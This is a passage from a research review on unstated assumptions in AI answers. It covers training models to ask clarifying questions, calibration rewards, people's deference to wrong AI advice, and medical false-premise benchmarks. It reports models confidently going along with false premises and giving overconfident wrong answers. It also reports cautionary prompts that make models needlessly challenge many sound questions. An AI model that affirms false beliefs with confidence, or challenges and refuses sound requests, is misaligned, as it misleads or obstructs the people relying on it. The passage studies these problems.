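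The experiment with people is valuable because most work on clarifying questions uses only simulated users. But people's satisfaction with a blog post or a personal statement is a poor indicator of whether it contains factual errors. In the experiment by Zheng and colleagues, people who had answered clarifying questions were also more satisfied, yet they accepted more flawed advice.

### Whether trained models ask too much

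Two methods from 2026 try to teach models both when to ask and what to ask. One of them, CIGAsk (Li, Wu and Meng, 2026, *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?*), uses a separate reward for each. The first adds 0.3 points when the model asks for clarification of an ambiguous question, and subtracts 0.3 when it answers an ambiguous question without asking or asks about a clear one. The second measures how useful the clarifying question was by comparing the probability that a fixed copy of the model assigns to the right answer with and without the user's reply. If the reply raises that probability from 20% to 80%, the gain is log(0.8/0.2), or about 1.4.

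In one example, a user asked for an operating loss from a table that covered both 2018 and 2019. A prompted model asked "Could you provide more context?", received the same question again and gave a wrong figure. The trained model asked which period the user meant and answered correctly. When trained without the reward for asking at the right time, the model asked for clarification on only 17% of ambiguous questions. It did so on 76% when trained without the reward for useful questions, but its answers after asking were less accurate.

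In *Don't Guess, Ask Wisely*, Zhang, Bao and colleagues (2026) took complete requests from users of a commercial assistant and made them vaguer. For example, "Help me summarize this article into five bullet points focusing on the economic implications" became "Help me work on this article". GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro asked a question in response to at most 11% of the vague requests.

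The team developed a training method called DialogGRPO to teach an existing model to ask questions. To map out possible conversations, a second language model that could see the missing details suggested several questions at each point, and a simulated user replied. Each question earned points for the details it obtained immediately and for the quality of the answers it could lead to later. The model being trained learned to favour questions that scored better than the alternatives at the same point.

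The next table shows how often models asked questions when they should have and when they shouldn't have. The methods can't be ranked against each other because the three tests differ too much.

| Test and model | Asked when needed | Asked when not needed |
|---|---|---|
| Questions about a passage: Llama 3.1 8B | 16% | 10% |
| The same model after CollabLLM training | 53% | 28% |
| Questions about financial tables: Qwen2.5-7B trained on examples | 0% | 0% |
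| The same model after CIGAsk training | 87% | 26% |
| Requests made vague: Qwen3.5-27B | 2% | 2% |
| The same model prompted to ask | 38–47% | 43% |
| The same model after DialogGRPO training | 88–91% | 5% |

With a false alarm rate of 26%, about 60% of CIGAsk's clarifying questions on the financial dataset would be unnecessary, because only about 16% of the dataset's questions are ambiguous. Out of 1,000 such questions, CIGAsk would ask about roughly 140 of the 160 ambiguous ones and 218 of the 840 clear ones. It asked less often on two sets of general knowledge questions, for 6% of one set and 9% of the other.

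DialogGRPO appears to have solved this problem, but its test may be unusually easy because requests like "Help me work on this article" are obviously vague. On AmbigQA, where ambiguity is harder to notice, the trained Qwen model asked for clarification on only 16% of the ambiguous questions, and a Gemma model trained the same way on 34%. Both had done so on 1% before training, so some of the skill carried over, but they still answered most of the ambiguous questions immediately.

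Training also improved how well the answers covered the details that users wanted. The coverage score rose by 0.15, from 0.49 to 0.64, when only the user's goal was vague, and by 0.16 on complete requests, where the model rarely asked anything. Zhang, Bao and colleagues credit the clarifying questions, but part of the improvement must have another cause, such as learning to address every detail in a request.

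Training can also make a model ask too little. In one training run from *When to Ask, When to Answer*, a model stopped asking a second question after about 8,000 practice conversations. By the end, it answered after one question in 84% of the cases that needed two or three.

None of these methods specifically rewards an answer that states its assumption. A model trained only to choose between asking and answering could learn to ask for details when an answer with one sentence stating its assumption would have been enough.

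### Rewards for calibrated confidence

If training rewards only correct answers, a model gains nothing by stating its confidence accurately. Adding a penalty based on the Brier score can reward accurate confidence. If an answer has probability p of being right and the model states confidence c, the expected penalty is p(1−c)² + (1−p)c², which is smallest when c equals p. For an answer with a 60% chance of being right, the expected penalty is 0.24 if the model states 60% confidence and 0.33 if it states 90%.

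*On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026) compared several such rewards on three models with about 2 to 4 billion parameters. Models became less overconfident as the reward depended less on correctness alone. The rewards that used the Brier score produced good calibration in the test shown for the smallest Qwen model. The main exception was a model that often answered in the wrong format.

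This approach needs questions with known answers, but Leng and colleagues proposed two methods that don't. One retrains the reward model to give higher scores to good replies when they state high confidence and to bad replies when they state low confidence. The other leaves the reward model unchanged and adjusts its scores. The adjusted reward is r + 2(r−a)(s−0.5), where r is the reply's score without its confidence statement, a is the recent average score and s is the stated confidence from 0 to 1. A reply that scores one point above average gains 0.8 points for stating 90% confidence, while a reply one point below average loses 0.8 points for stating the same confidence.

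Compared with standard training, using the retrained reward model lowered Llama 3 8B's calibration error on school mathematics problems by 6.44 points and raised its accuracy by 2.73 points. Correcting the reward model reduced overconfidence, which is the best evidence here that biased reward models cause it. But both methods rely on the reward model's score for a reply instead of checking whether the reply is correct, so a persuasive wrong answer can still earn a reward for high confidence.

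A calibration reward would discourage confident answers that accept a false premise only if some training questions contained false premises and the grader marked those answers wrong.

### What OpenAI's rules ask for

OpenAI's Model Spec, the company's formal framework for model behaviour (*Inside our approach to the Model Spec*, 2026), treats assumptions and uncertainty as separate problems. Under the October 2025 version, models should notice when the best action depends on what they take the user to want, and check with the user when that makes sense, so that they don't pursue the wrong goal. They should also express uncertainty, among other things, to limit the harm from mistakes on a task they have understood. In its summary of the document, OpenAI asks models to "clarify assumptions and uncertain details".

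According to Zvi Mowshowitz's *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, the instructions to state assumptions and to express uncertainty are both guidelines, and OpenAI lets users and developers override many of its guidelines. A developer who wants short answers without caveats can therefore turn some of this behaviour off.

The Model Spec ranks giving no answer above giving a hedged wrong answer, and a hedged wrong answer above a confident wrong one. Some of the training signals described above conflict with this ranking. Right-or-wrong grading gives all three the same score, and the five reward models that Fein and colleagues tested gave higher scores to confident wrong answers than to hedged ones.

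## How people judge when a confident answer is at hand

The earlier formula for a silent answer assumed the user never notices when the model is wrong. If users often noticed, overconfident models would do much less harm. Experiments suggest people miss most of a model's errors, but in records of real conversations, users rework its replies far more often than they copy them.

### Film questions with wrong advice

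*AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) reports five experiments with 3,132 people. Every participant got the same six questions about visual details in films, such as what vehicle Monica drives in the Italian comedy *Like a Cat on a Highway*, and could decline to answer any of them. The researchers chose details that online texts rarely mention, so that the model in the experiments, Step 3.5 Flash, would almost always get them wrong. It answered that Monica drives a Fiat 500, but she drives a Toyota Aygo.

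In Study 1a, one group could send each question to the model and the other had no AI. The model failed to respond to about 10% of requests, so in Study 1b the team showed wrong answers recorded earlier. Study 2 added confidence ratings and, for half the participants, payment. They gained 10 cents for a right answer, lost 10 cents for a wrong one and got nothing for declining to answer. Study 3 dropped the confidence ratings, because they might have encouraged guessing, and reminded people of the payment at every question. In Study 4, the advice appeared whether or not people wanted it.

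| Study | Paid for accuracy | "I don't know" without AI | "I don't know" with AI | Correct without AI | Correct with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1a (314 people) | No | 36% | 6% | – | – |
| 1b (310) | No | 44% | 3% | – | – |
| 2 (812) | No | 17% | 1% | 28% | 10% |
| 2 | Yes | 21% | 2% | 33% | 17% |
| 3 (843) | No | 32% | 2% | 28% | 11% |
| 3 | Yes | 41% | 8% | 27% | 16% |
| 4 (853) | No | 35% | 1% | 27% | 7% |
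| 4 | Yes | 39% | 7% | 27% | 14% |

The advice made people less likely to admit ignorance and also less likely to answer correctly. In Study 2, unpaid participants without AI got 28 of every 100 questions right, declined to answer 17 and got 55 wrong. Those with AI got 10 right, declined 1 and got 89 wrong.

Even so, people with AI were much more confident. In Study 2, mean confidence was 75.9 out of 100 with AI and 29.6 without it. People also rated their confidence when they declined to answer, which lowers the average for the group without AI. But even if all those ratings were zero, that group would have averaged only about 36 on the questions it answered.

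Under the payment rule, answering is worthwhile only if a participant is more than 50% sure. Paid participants with AI had a mean confidence of 73.5, so most of their answers probably seemed worthwhile to them. But they lost about 6 cents per question, compared with about 1 cent for paid participants without AI. Their main mistake seems to have been overconfidence rather than how they weighed the risk.

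Paying participants helped only partly. In Study 3, paid participants asked for advice less often than unpaid ones (4.5 times out of six, against 5.3) and got more answers right. In Study 4, participants could not avoid the advice, but payment still raised accuracy from 7% to 14%, so paid participants must have overruled the advice more often. People who had no advice were still twice as accurate as the paid participants. The payments were small, and larger ones might have helped more.

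This design isolates deference to bad advice, so it cannot show the net effect of using good models. The participants' deference may also have been sensible delegation. Marcoccia and colleagues argue that it can't have been, because the advice was wrong, but the participants didn't know that, and someone who has never seen a film may reasonably expect a chat model to know more about it. When the team put the same questions to GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, all three missed the question about Monica's car but were often right about the rest. People using one of those models might have said "I don't know" just as rarely and been right much more often, which would be a net benefit.

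### Puzzles with right and wrong advice

Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, tested good advice as well as bad. Their 1,372 participants solved puzzles that have a tempting wrong answer. In the best-known puzzle of this type, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Many people say the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5. The experiments used seven reworded puzzles, and participants could choose to consult an assistant based on GPT-4o. Hidden instructions made the assistant give the right answer to some puzzles and the tempting wrong answer to others, each with a short explanation.

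In the first experiment, people without the assistant solved 45.8% of the puzzles. People with access to it solved 71.0% when it was right and 31.5% when it was wrong. They consulted it on just over half the puzzles, and when they did, they followed 93% of its right answers and 80% of its wrong ones. Shaw and Nave call this "cognitive surrender", adopting an AI's answer with minimal scrutiny.

The 80% figure overstates the assistant's influence because many people would have reached the same tempting answer on their own. The 14-point fall in accuracy is a better measure of the harm. People consulted the assistant on only 53% of the puzzles where it was wrong, so accuracy on the ones they asked about probably fell by closer to 27 points.

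If users of a chat model likewise rejected a fifth of its wrong answers, the expected loss from answering without mentioning the assumption would fall from 10 to 8 in the earlier worked example with L = 100. That is still higher than the expected loss from stating the assumption (5.0) or asking about it (4.5).

The assistant was wrong about half the time, yet people with access to it did slightly better than people without it (51% against 46%). If people followed a better or worse assistant just as readily, these figures suggest that access would raise average accuracy whenever the assistant was right more than roughly 36% of the time. With an assistant that was right 90% of the time, people would solve about 67% of the puzzles, but they would do worse on the 10% it got wrong than they would have done alone. A good model can therefore improve people's decisions on average even if they are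 poor at catching its errors.

Access to the assistant also raised mean confidence from 65% to 77%. In the third experiment, where people rated each answer separately, their confidence was about the same when the advice was right as when it was wrong.

That experiment also tested a way to make people more careful. Some participants earned 20 cents and a ticket in a $20 lottery for each right answer, and learned immediately whether they had got each puzzle right. They rejected 42% of the wrong advice they received, compared with 20% in the control group, and followed 92% of the right advice, compared with 88%. So they had become better at telling right advice from wrong, not just more suspicious. But they still solved only 45.5% of the puzzles when the advice was wrong, compared with 64.2% when they worked without the assistant.

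Shaw and Nave introduced the money and the feedback together, so nobody can say which of them helped. I suspect the feedback mattered a good deal, because it let people discover that the assistant was unreliable. Users of a chat service seldom get such prompt correction. In the second experiment, a 30-second time limit lowered accuracy overall, and people were still much more accurate when the advice was right than when it was wrong. Across the experiments, people who trusted AI more were more likely to follow wrong advice, and people who did better on a short intelligence test were less likely to follow it.

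### Plans with a step missing

An unstated assumption often gives readers no claim to disagree with. Colombatto, Rintel and Tankelevitch (2025), in *Metacognition and Confidence Dynamics in Advice Taking from Generative AI*, came closer to reproducing this situation by deleting an important step from each piece of advice. Their participants planned four events, including a camping trip and a dinner party.

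In the first experiment, 200 people could ask GPT-4 for advice and did so 81% of the time. Those who took it included the missing step in 15% of their plans, while those who declined it did so in 30%. People who asked were less sure of their own planning, so the two groups may have differed from the start. The second experiment therefore randomly assigned 300 people to receive advice or not, and deleted three steps instead of one. People with advice supplied 18% of the missing steps, compared with 25% for people without it.

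The advice still improved the plans overall. In the second experiment, plans written with advice covered 55.5% of the steps in a reference answer, compared with 43.5% for plans written without it. GPT-4 did the scoring, which may have favoured text that people copied from GPT-4, but the advice clearly supplied many things that people would have left out.

People who saw the incomplete advice ended up more confident in the AI than people who did not. Colombatto and colleagues also conclude that advice raised people's confidence in themselves, but the evidence for this is weaker. In the second experiment, the two groups did not differ overall in self-confidence. Confidence before the task predicted confidence afterwards less strongly among people who received advice, which is consistent with advice raising confidence in those who began unsure and lowering it in those who began confident.

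### When a model voices doubt

If people defer to a confident answer, a model might help them by sounding less sure. In the data from *Relying on the Unreliable*, people relied on an answer 96% of the time when it began "I am certain it's", 52% of the time when it began "I'm pretty sure it's", and never when it began "I'm not completely sure, maybe it's". Every figure is a multiple of 4%, which suggests only about 25 judgements per phrase, but the differences are far too large to be chance.

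Reducing people's reliance on wrong answers in particular is harder than reducing their reliance overall. A 2024 experiment by Kim and colleagues, reported in *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (Villavicencio, Pan and Wang, 2026), suggests that phrasing can help. People relied less on a model when it was wrong if it said "I'm not sure, but...", while the impersonal "there is an uncertainty, but..." was less effective. *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026) describes a less encouraging result, in which hedging lowered people's confidence and their acceptance of answers without improving accuracy.

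Whether hedging helps people depends largely on which answers the model hedges. Suppose a model gives 80 right answers and 20 wrong ones, and people reject 30% of the answers it hedges. If it hedges half of each kind, they reject 12 right answers and 3 wrong ones. If it hedges 15 of the wrong answers and 8 of the right ones, they reject four or five wrong answers and two or three right ones. The models Wagner tested were nearly as confident about questions with false premises as about sound ones, so if they hedged according to their confidence, the result would resemble the first case.

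Villavicencio and colleagues tried more detailed ways of showing uncertainty. They gave 192 people eight difficult medical questions with answers from GPT-4o mini, half of them wrong. Some participants saw no sign of uncertainty. Others saw one figure for the whole answer, a figure for each step of the reasoning, or shading on the words that the model had given a lower probability.

Shading the words made people agree with the model more. The other two displays did not increase agreement but made people less confident in their own answers. People who saw a figure for each step also searched the web and opened the supplied links less often, as though the figures were a substitute for checking. No display reliably improved accuracy.

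The three displays used different estimates of uncertainty as well as different graphics, so the level of detail may not explain the results. The team also kept the model's estimates even when they gave high confidence to wrong answers, so the experiment tested this model's actual estimates. A better-calibrated model might have helped people more.

Evidence that people can inspect may work better than a general statement of doubt. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026) summarises an experiment in which explanations increased reliance on both right and wrong answers, while sources and visible contradictions were associated with less reliance on wrong ones. However, *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026) cites a finding that citations can increase trust even when they only weakly support a claim.

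In *The Decision to Verify* (2026), people agreed with a chatbot's wrong answers more when it was warm than when it was neutral. Some never used the fact-checking tools they had, while others checked every answer.

### A quarter of a million conversations

Outside the laboratory, people seem more active. In *Human–AI Collaboration at Scale*, Shao, Zhao and colleagues (2026) studied 249,834 conversations held on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat service, over two weeks in April and May 2026. To protect privacy, the researchers did not read the conversations. Anthropic had a language model answer set questions about each one and gave the researchers totals for groups of similar conversations.

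The model scored the stakes by how hard the outcome would be to undo, who would see it and how much damage an error could do. It then assigned the conversation to one of four tiers.

| Tier | Example | Share of assessable conversations | User reworked the output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ephemeral | Personal notes | 20% | 46% |
| Operational | Update to internal documentation | 24% | 49% |
| Consequential | Client email that needs careful wording | 44% | 60% |
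| High stakes | Regulatory filing | 12% | 52% |

The top two tiers make up 56% of the conversations that the model could assess, but about 37% of all conversations, because 34% had no task to assess. The scoring also fits advice badly because it excludes plain questions that don't lead to a document or other product. "Can I take ibuprofen for pain?" might not count, however harmful a wrong answer would be.

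Users appeared to take more care as the stakes rose. The share who used the output unmodified fell from 21% in the lowest tier to 13% in the highest, and the average conversation grew from 6.5 to 12.4 turns. At the highest stakes, however, the share who reworked the output fell from 60% to 52%, while the share who mainly asked for explanations or more detail rose from 11% to 21%.

Shao and colleagues treat this last change as closer scrutiny in their results, but in their conclusion they warn that it may weaken human oversight where it matters most. The data fit both readings, because someone who asks for an explanation may then check the answer or simply accept it. Different people also bring different tasks, so the figures don't show that the same person becomes more careful when more is at stake.

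The team also looked for obstacles, which it calls "friction" whether or not anyone intended them. Obstacles such as misunderstandings, wrong outputs and failed attempts appeared in 49.7% of conversations. In 42.0% of these cases, an incomplete request led the model to misinterpret the user, and in another 18.8%, the incomplete request was itself the main cause. By this count, missing details contributed to an obstacle in about 30% of all conversations.

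Obstacles were often productive, meaning they led to a clearer request, a better result or some learning. Users tried to recover in 78.7% of the conversations that had an obstacle. When they challenged the model's reasoning, the outcome was productive 81.5% of the time, and when they corrected a factual error, 76.8% of the time. These users may have done well because they already knew what was wrong. Users restarted within the same chat only 0.8% of the time, though it's unclear from the data how many opened a new chat, which Laban's team advises.

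All of these labels come from a language model, and the researchers checked them only lightly. For each question, they compared the model's labels with their own on ten conversations from another dataset. The labels matched 56% of the time at first, and the researchers revised the instructions until all ten matched. A perfect score on ten new conversations would still be compatible with an error rate of about 25%, and this score is weaker evidence because the researchers tuned the instructions on the same ten conversations. The data also come from one provider and leave out its agents, such as Claude Code.

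### Why both sets of results can hold

People can rework a reply without checking it. Someone who asks for a letter to a landlord may change the tone, add dates and cut a paragraph, but leave in a false claim about the notice period. Shao and colleagues would count these edits as active use, while an experiment that measured whether people caught the false claim would record a missed error.

The labelling model could record an obstacle only if the transcript showed some difficulty, so a wrong assumption that both the user and the assistant accepted would look like a smooth exchange. As *Signals, Evidence, and Context* points out, transcripts show what users say next but mostly not what they believe or later decide. The 49.7% is therefore a poor guide to how many errors users missed.

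People in the two settings also knew different things. Few people answering the film questions could recall the colour of a cartoon turtle, but people generally know their own clients, code and plans. This helps them notice when a reply doesn't fit their situation. They are less likely to notice a false statement about law or medicine, and may have asked because they didn't know the subject.

The two kinds of evidence agree fairly well on the effect of stakes. Small payments made people in the experiments consult the AI less and overrule it more, and users of Claude.ai copied less when more depended on the result. In the experiments, where the right answers were known, the extra care recovered only part of the accuracy lost to bad advice. Nobody can make the same comparison for the Claude.ai conversations, because the researchers had no record of which replies were wrong.

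## Unchecked assumptions in medicine

Medical specialists can judge whether a reply is wrong and how badly it could hurt someone. Nobody could do this for the Claude.ai conversations. But much of the medical research uses exam questions instead of patients, and a model that has to pick one option from a list can't ask for a missing detail or qualify its answer.

### Exam questions with the right answer removed

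Multiple-choice exams normally include the right answer among the options, but a patient may ask a question that leaves it out. For example, someone might ask whether a rash is eczema or psoriasis when it is ringworm, and a good reply would reject both suggestions.

In *CLEAR*, Guo, Yan and colleagues (2026) tested whether models reject a list of wrong options. They took 1,200 questions from each of three sources: Indian medical entrance exams, the US medical licensing exam, and difficult real cases from the journals of the American Medical Association. In some versions, they replaced the right answer with "None of the above" and told the model to choose it after ruling out everything else. Other versions offered "I don't know" or "I need assistance" instead. They also varied the number of wrong options. They tested 17 models and collected more than 2.6 million replies.

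When the real cases offered only three wrong answers and "None of the above", GPT-5.2 chose "None of the above" about half the time and GPT-4o chose it 30% of the time. Every Gemma 3 model did worse than the 25% expected from random guessing. GPT-5.2 avoided the wrong answers less often when the alternative was "I don't know" (about 25% of cases) or "I need assistance" (20%). When "None of the above" and "I don't know" appeared together, the 17 models on average chose "I don't know" in 5% of the real cases and a wrong answer in 71%.

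Guo and colleagues subtract a model's rate of rejecting wrong options from its accuracy when the right answer is present, and call the difference the "humility deficit". It tends to grow with model size. That doesn't mean that larger models are worse at rejecting bad options, because the difference also grows when accuracy improves. GPT-5.2 rejected them much more often than the Gemma models did. (The team writes in its discussion that GPT-5.2 abstained least of all the models, which contradicts its results.)

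In *When Confidence Fails*, Tahermazandarani, Mahmood and colleagues (2026) also asked models how confident they were. The researchers replaced the right answer to each of 500 Indian exam questions with "Insufficient information to determine the correct answer". The table's last column shows how the same models did on the original questions.

| Model | Chose "insufficient information" | Average confidence | Wrong with high confidence (above 80%) | Wrong with high confidence on the original questions |
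|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 38% | 86% | 43% | 18% |
| GPT-4o mini | 37% | 87% | 42% | 25% |
| Mistral 7B | 24% | nearly 100% | 76% | 50% |
| GPT-5 | 19% | 69% | 19% | 3% |
| Llama 3 8B | 16% | 97% | 83% | 22% |

GPT-5 abstained half as often as GPT-4o, but it gave fewer confident wrong answers. About 23% of its wrong answers came with high confidence, compared with 69% for GPT-4o. GPT-5's average confidence fell from 81% on the original questions to 69% once the right answer was removed, even when it didn't abstain. A test that counted only abstentions would have ranked GPT-5 below GPT-4o without measuring how confident either model was.

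Both teams describe their tests as measuring how models handle missing information or uncertainty, but the tests are better evidence of how models handle the false premise that one of the options is right. Removing the right answer from the list doesn't remove any information about the patient. A model that can work out the right treatment still has enough information when that treatment isn't listed, so "Insufficient information" is strictly speaking a false answer. So is "I don't know", which may partly explain why models chose it less often than "None of the above".

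Tahermazandarani and colleagues also added warnings to the original questions, such as a note that some clinical details might be incomplete. Accuracy and confidence changed little, which the team treats as a failure to recognise uncertainty. But the questions still contained all their original information, so ignoring the warning was usually right. The strongest warning did reduce GPT-4o mini's confident errors from 25% to 16%.

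The multiple-choice format probably makes the models look worse than they would in conversation. In half of the CLEAR tests, the model had to answer with a single token. In a chat, it could say that the rash looks like neither condition, or name the better treatment that wasn't listed. The results apply more directly to software that makes a model choose from a fixed list of options.

### Asking for the missing detail

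Liu and colleagues, whose ibuprofen question appeared earlier, had GPT-4o make clear exam questions ambiguous by leaving out clinical details, using vaguer words or adding a mild contradiction. Human reviewers agreed more than 95% of the time that the rewritten questions were ambiguous, fluent and still on the same topic.

The team then built a probe, a small program that reads ambiguity from a model's internal activity before the model answers. Each layer of the network represents the question as a long list of numbers. The probe takes the list a from one layer, at the last token of the prompt, and computes

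score = σ(w·a + b).

Here w is a list of weights, one for each number in a, and b is a constant. The function σ turns the result into a score between 0 and 1. The researchers set the weights using 960 questions labelled as clear (0) or ambiguous (1), and chose the layer that best separated the two kinds. If the score is above 0.5, the system asks the user for more detail before it answers.

In one example, a user asks what to use for a red, itchy rash on the arm. The score is 0.82, so the system asks about age, how long the rash has lasted, other symptoms, medical history, medicines and recent exposures. The user replies that the rash appeared yesterday, after they tried a new scented lotion, and that they have no fever or swelling. The score falls to 0.39, and the model suggests hydrocortisone cream.

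The probe's AUROC across four small open models was at least 0.97 on new questions from the two exams used to develop it, and between 0.89 and 1.00 on a third set. It added less than a tenth of a second to a reply, while methods that compare several sampled answers took 10 to 35 seconds. Asking for clarification raised accuracy by 9.48 percentage points on average. The gain ranged from 4.8 to 17.5 points, depending on the model and the questions.

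The near-perfect scores may partly reflect how the team made the questions. GPT-4o wrote the ambiguous versions and people wrote most of the clear ones, so the probe could have learned to recognise GPT-4o's vague style. Liu and colleagues could have tested for this with a classifier based only on the questions' words, like the one Wagner used, but they did not include one among the six methods they compared with their probe.

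The gain in accuracy is weak evidence of how well the probe decides when to ask. The researchers measured it only on ambiguous questions, so needless requests for clarification could not lower the score. They also simulated the user's reply by substituting the original exam question, which assumes that every patient can supply exactly the details a doctor would have written down. A system that always asked would probably have scored at least as well. The 9.48-point gain is therefore better read as an estimate of how much the missing details improve a model's accuracy on multiple-choice questions.

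The probe also doesn't identify which detail is missing, which is why the system asked the user with the rash about six things at once. *A knowledge-guided agentic framework for mitigating patient-context ambiguity in health queries* (Abbasian, Farahani and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that asks more specific questions. It uses a graph of medical knowledge to list the possible answers to a query and the facts about the patient that would distinguish between them. It then asks a few questions to eliminate possibilities and passes the results to a chat model.

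The first test used 1,034 descriptions of patients with some symptoms withheld. GPT-5.5 put the exact diagnosis first in 1.6% of cases without the extra questions and 62% with them. That comparison exaggerates the benefit. A program that always answered "viral sinusitis" would have been right in 29% of cases, so the models must often have given a reasonable diagnosis under a different name or at a different level of detail. When any diagnosis in the right broad category counted, the extra questions raised GPT-5.5's score from 81% to 89%.

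In the second test, the system judged whether a food was safe for someone with a health condition that the first message didn't mention. Of the 487 foods, 186 were unsafe and 301 were safe. The table compares the system's immediate answers with those it gave after asking its questions.

| Model | Unsafe foods called safe: immediately | After questions | Safe foods called unsafe: immediately | After questions |
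|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 42 | 6 | 49 | 34 |
| GPT-5.5 | 22 | 14 | 35 | 38 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 5 | 26 | 46 | 21 |

Claude clearly did better when given information about the person. Gemini had been cautious without this information but became less cautious when given it, approving 21 more unsafe foods and wrongly ruling out 25 fewer safe ones. That is an improvement only if approving an unsafe food is hardly worse than ruling out a safe one, and for someone with a serious allergy it is much worse.

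### Mistaken beliefs about cancer and drugs

Patients can supply every relevant detail and still be wrong about their disease. In an example from *Cancer-Myth* (Zhu, Chen and colleagues, 2025), someone writes that their 70-year-old mother has advanced lymphoma and that companions say there will be no treatment at this stage, and asks what to expect. The model describes palliative and hospice care, although lymphoma is treatable and sometimes curable even when advanced. Someone who trusts that reply might not ask an oncologist about treatment.

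Zhu and colleagues asked three cancer physicians to rate answers to 25 questions from the website of CancerCare, a support organisation, without knowing who or what had written them. GPT-4 Turbo averaged 4.13 out of 5, while the licensed social workers who answer questions for the site averaged 3.20. The physicians found the models' advice generally good. But they also noticed, although the study was not testing for this, that the models often did not correct patients' misunderstandings.

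The team collected 994 myths about cancer and had language models write patients' questions based on them. It kept the questions where a model had failed to correct the false belief. Physicians then checked that each belief was false and that the suggested correction was sound, which left 585 questions. GPT-5 fully corrected the false belief in 42.1% of them, Gemini 2.5 Pro in 41.4% and Claude 4 Sonnet in 40.0%. All the models did badly with beliefs that no treatment is possible or that a side effect is inevitable, such as needing a colostomy bag for life after colorectal cancer.

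These figures don't measure how often the models would mislead real patients, because the team selected questions that older models had failed. A partial correction also counted as a failure, and some of the beliefs are not clearly false. One user asks how often a brother with melanoma should have his skin examined, and the expected correction is that melanoma can also develop in the eyes or internal organs. That is worth knowing, but a sensible schedule for skin checks would also be a good answer.

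The team tried two ways to make models more careful. The first was a cautionary prompt refined by an automatic search. The second added a monitor to MDAgents, a system in which several copies of GPT-4o discuss a case in different roles. The team measured false alarms on 150 questions that physicians had found to contain no false belief.

| System | False beliefs corrected | Sound questions wrongly challenged |
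|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 12% | 12% |
| GPT-4o with the cautionary prompt | 68% | 41% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 41% | 4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro with the cautionary prompt | 88% | 32% |
| MDAgents | 2% | 10% |
| MDAgents with a monitor | 81% | 65% |

If 100 of 1,000 patients held a false belief, Gemini would, at these rates, correct 41 of them without the prompt and 88 with it. It would also wrongly challenge 36 of the other 900 patients without the prompt and 288 with it, or about five more needless challenges for each additional correction. That might be acceptable when the false belief could lead someone to give up a chance of a cure and a needless challenge would only cause some extra reading or worry.

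The false alarms might be less frequent in practice. Language models had already flagged the 150 sound questions as containing false beliefs, so these questions were unusually easy to mistake for flawed ones. The prompt also lowered Gemini's score on US medical licensing questions from 92% to 85%, and Gemini did worse on the other four medical tests too.

A request about medicines can also rest on a false premise, such as asking why Nurofen is safer than ibuprofen when Nurofen is a brand of ibuprofen. Guo and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Chen and colleagues, *When helpfulness backfires*, which found that models tend to go along with illogical requests to distinguish brand-name drugs from their generic equivalents, and often justify the false assumption confidently.

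### Which errors could change a treatment

An invented citation and an invented treatment both count as hallucinations, but only the treatment is likely to hurt a patient directly. In *Severity Stratification Changes What Hallucination Rates Mean*, Allaf and Ozcan (2026) measured the two separately. They gave five models 100 questions about orthodontics, 45 of which mentioned something that doesn't exist, such as a fictitious bracket system or treatment protocol. Of the 500 replies, 449 (90%) contained at least one hallucination by the usual broad definition, but only 65 (13%) contained an error that the researchers judged capable of changing a treatment.

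Most of the difference came from citations. Llama 3.3 gave almost 11 per reply and Claude Opus 4.5 gave three. The databases had no record of nearly half of Llama's citations and 16% of Claude's. As a result, every reply from Llama contained a hallucination, compared with 73% of Claude's replies. The rate of errors that could change a treatment ranged only from 10% to 16% across the five models, and no two differed reliably. A much lower hallucination rate was therefore poor evidence that a model was safer. The broad definition of hallucination also counted 78 replies solely because a request to a citation database had failed.

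False premises appeared to matter much more than the choice of model. Sixty of the 65 serious errors were in replies to questions that mentioned something invented. These questions led to serious errors 27% of the time, compared with 2% for the others. The scoring rules explain part of this difference, because a reply could count as describing an invented protocol only if the question had mentioned something invented.

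The researchers also assigned severity mostly by category. They counted a reply as serious if it discussed an invented protocol at length without expressing doubt, and nobody judged how much harm that particular reply could do. Under the other definitions that Allaf and Ozcan tried, the overall hallucination rate was still between 2 and 8 times the rate of serious errors, so the size of the difference is uncertain.

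A model's stated confidence doesn't reliably identify serious errors. Shin, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Patient-Facing Radiology Communication with LLMs*, had three older models answer simulated patients' questions about 200 radiology reports and rate their own confidence from 1 to 10. Claude 3.5 Sonnet rated its confidence at 8 or higher for 62% of its errors that could endanger a patient, GPT-4o mini for 94% and Grok for all of them. The models answered 98% of questions about terms accurately, but only 82% of questions about how certain a diagnosis was.

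### Advice that leaves something out

Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues (2025), in *First, do NOHARM*, measured potential harm in more detail. They based 100 cases on written questions that primary care doctors had sent to specialists at Stanford. Across these cases, they listed 4,249 actions a doctor might take, such as ordering a urine test or starting an antibiotic. Three physicians rated each action for its benefits and harms. A model made an error if it recommended a harmful action or left out a necessary one, and an error counted as severe only if all three physicians had rated it severe.

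The team tested 20 recent language models and four clinical tools that search medical sources before answering. A doctor who followed the advice as a complete plan could have caused severe harm in 2.9% to 24.6% of cases, depending on the system. The clinical tools had the lowest rates. Omissions made up more than 80% of the severe errors.

In one case, a woman with advanced melanoma had reacted severely to the cancer drug nivolumab but wanted to continue taking it. GPT-5.5 advised cancelling the next dose and consulting her oncologist and an allergy specialist. Gemini 2.5 Pro advised a cautious second attempt, reasoning that she wanted to continue and had no alternatives. That advice depended on her having no alternatives, which the model assumed and the shortened version of the case does not state.

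*IatroBench* (2026) scored six models on harm from omissions and harm from wrong advice, and all six scored higher for omissions. GPT-5.2, for example, scored 1.13 for omissions and 0.09 for wrong advice. *No-Harm-Jury* (2026) cites a study by Draelos and colleagues in which 5 to 13% of four older models' replies to patients' questions were unsafe.

Omissions matter here because they can hide assumptions. A plain "yes" to the ibuprofen question does this, and the reader sees nothing false in it. Colombatto's participants supplied few of the steps missing from their advice.

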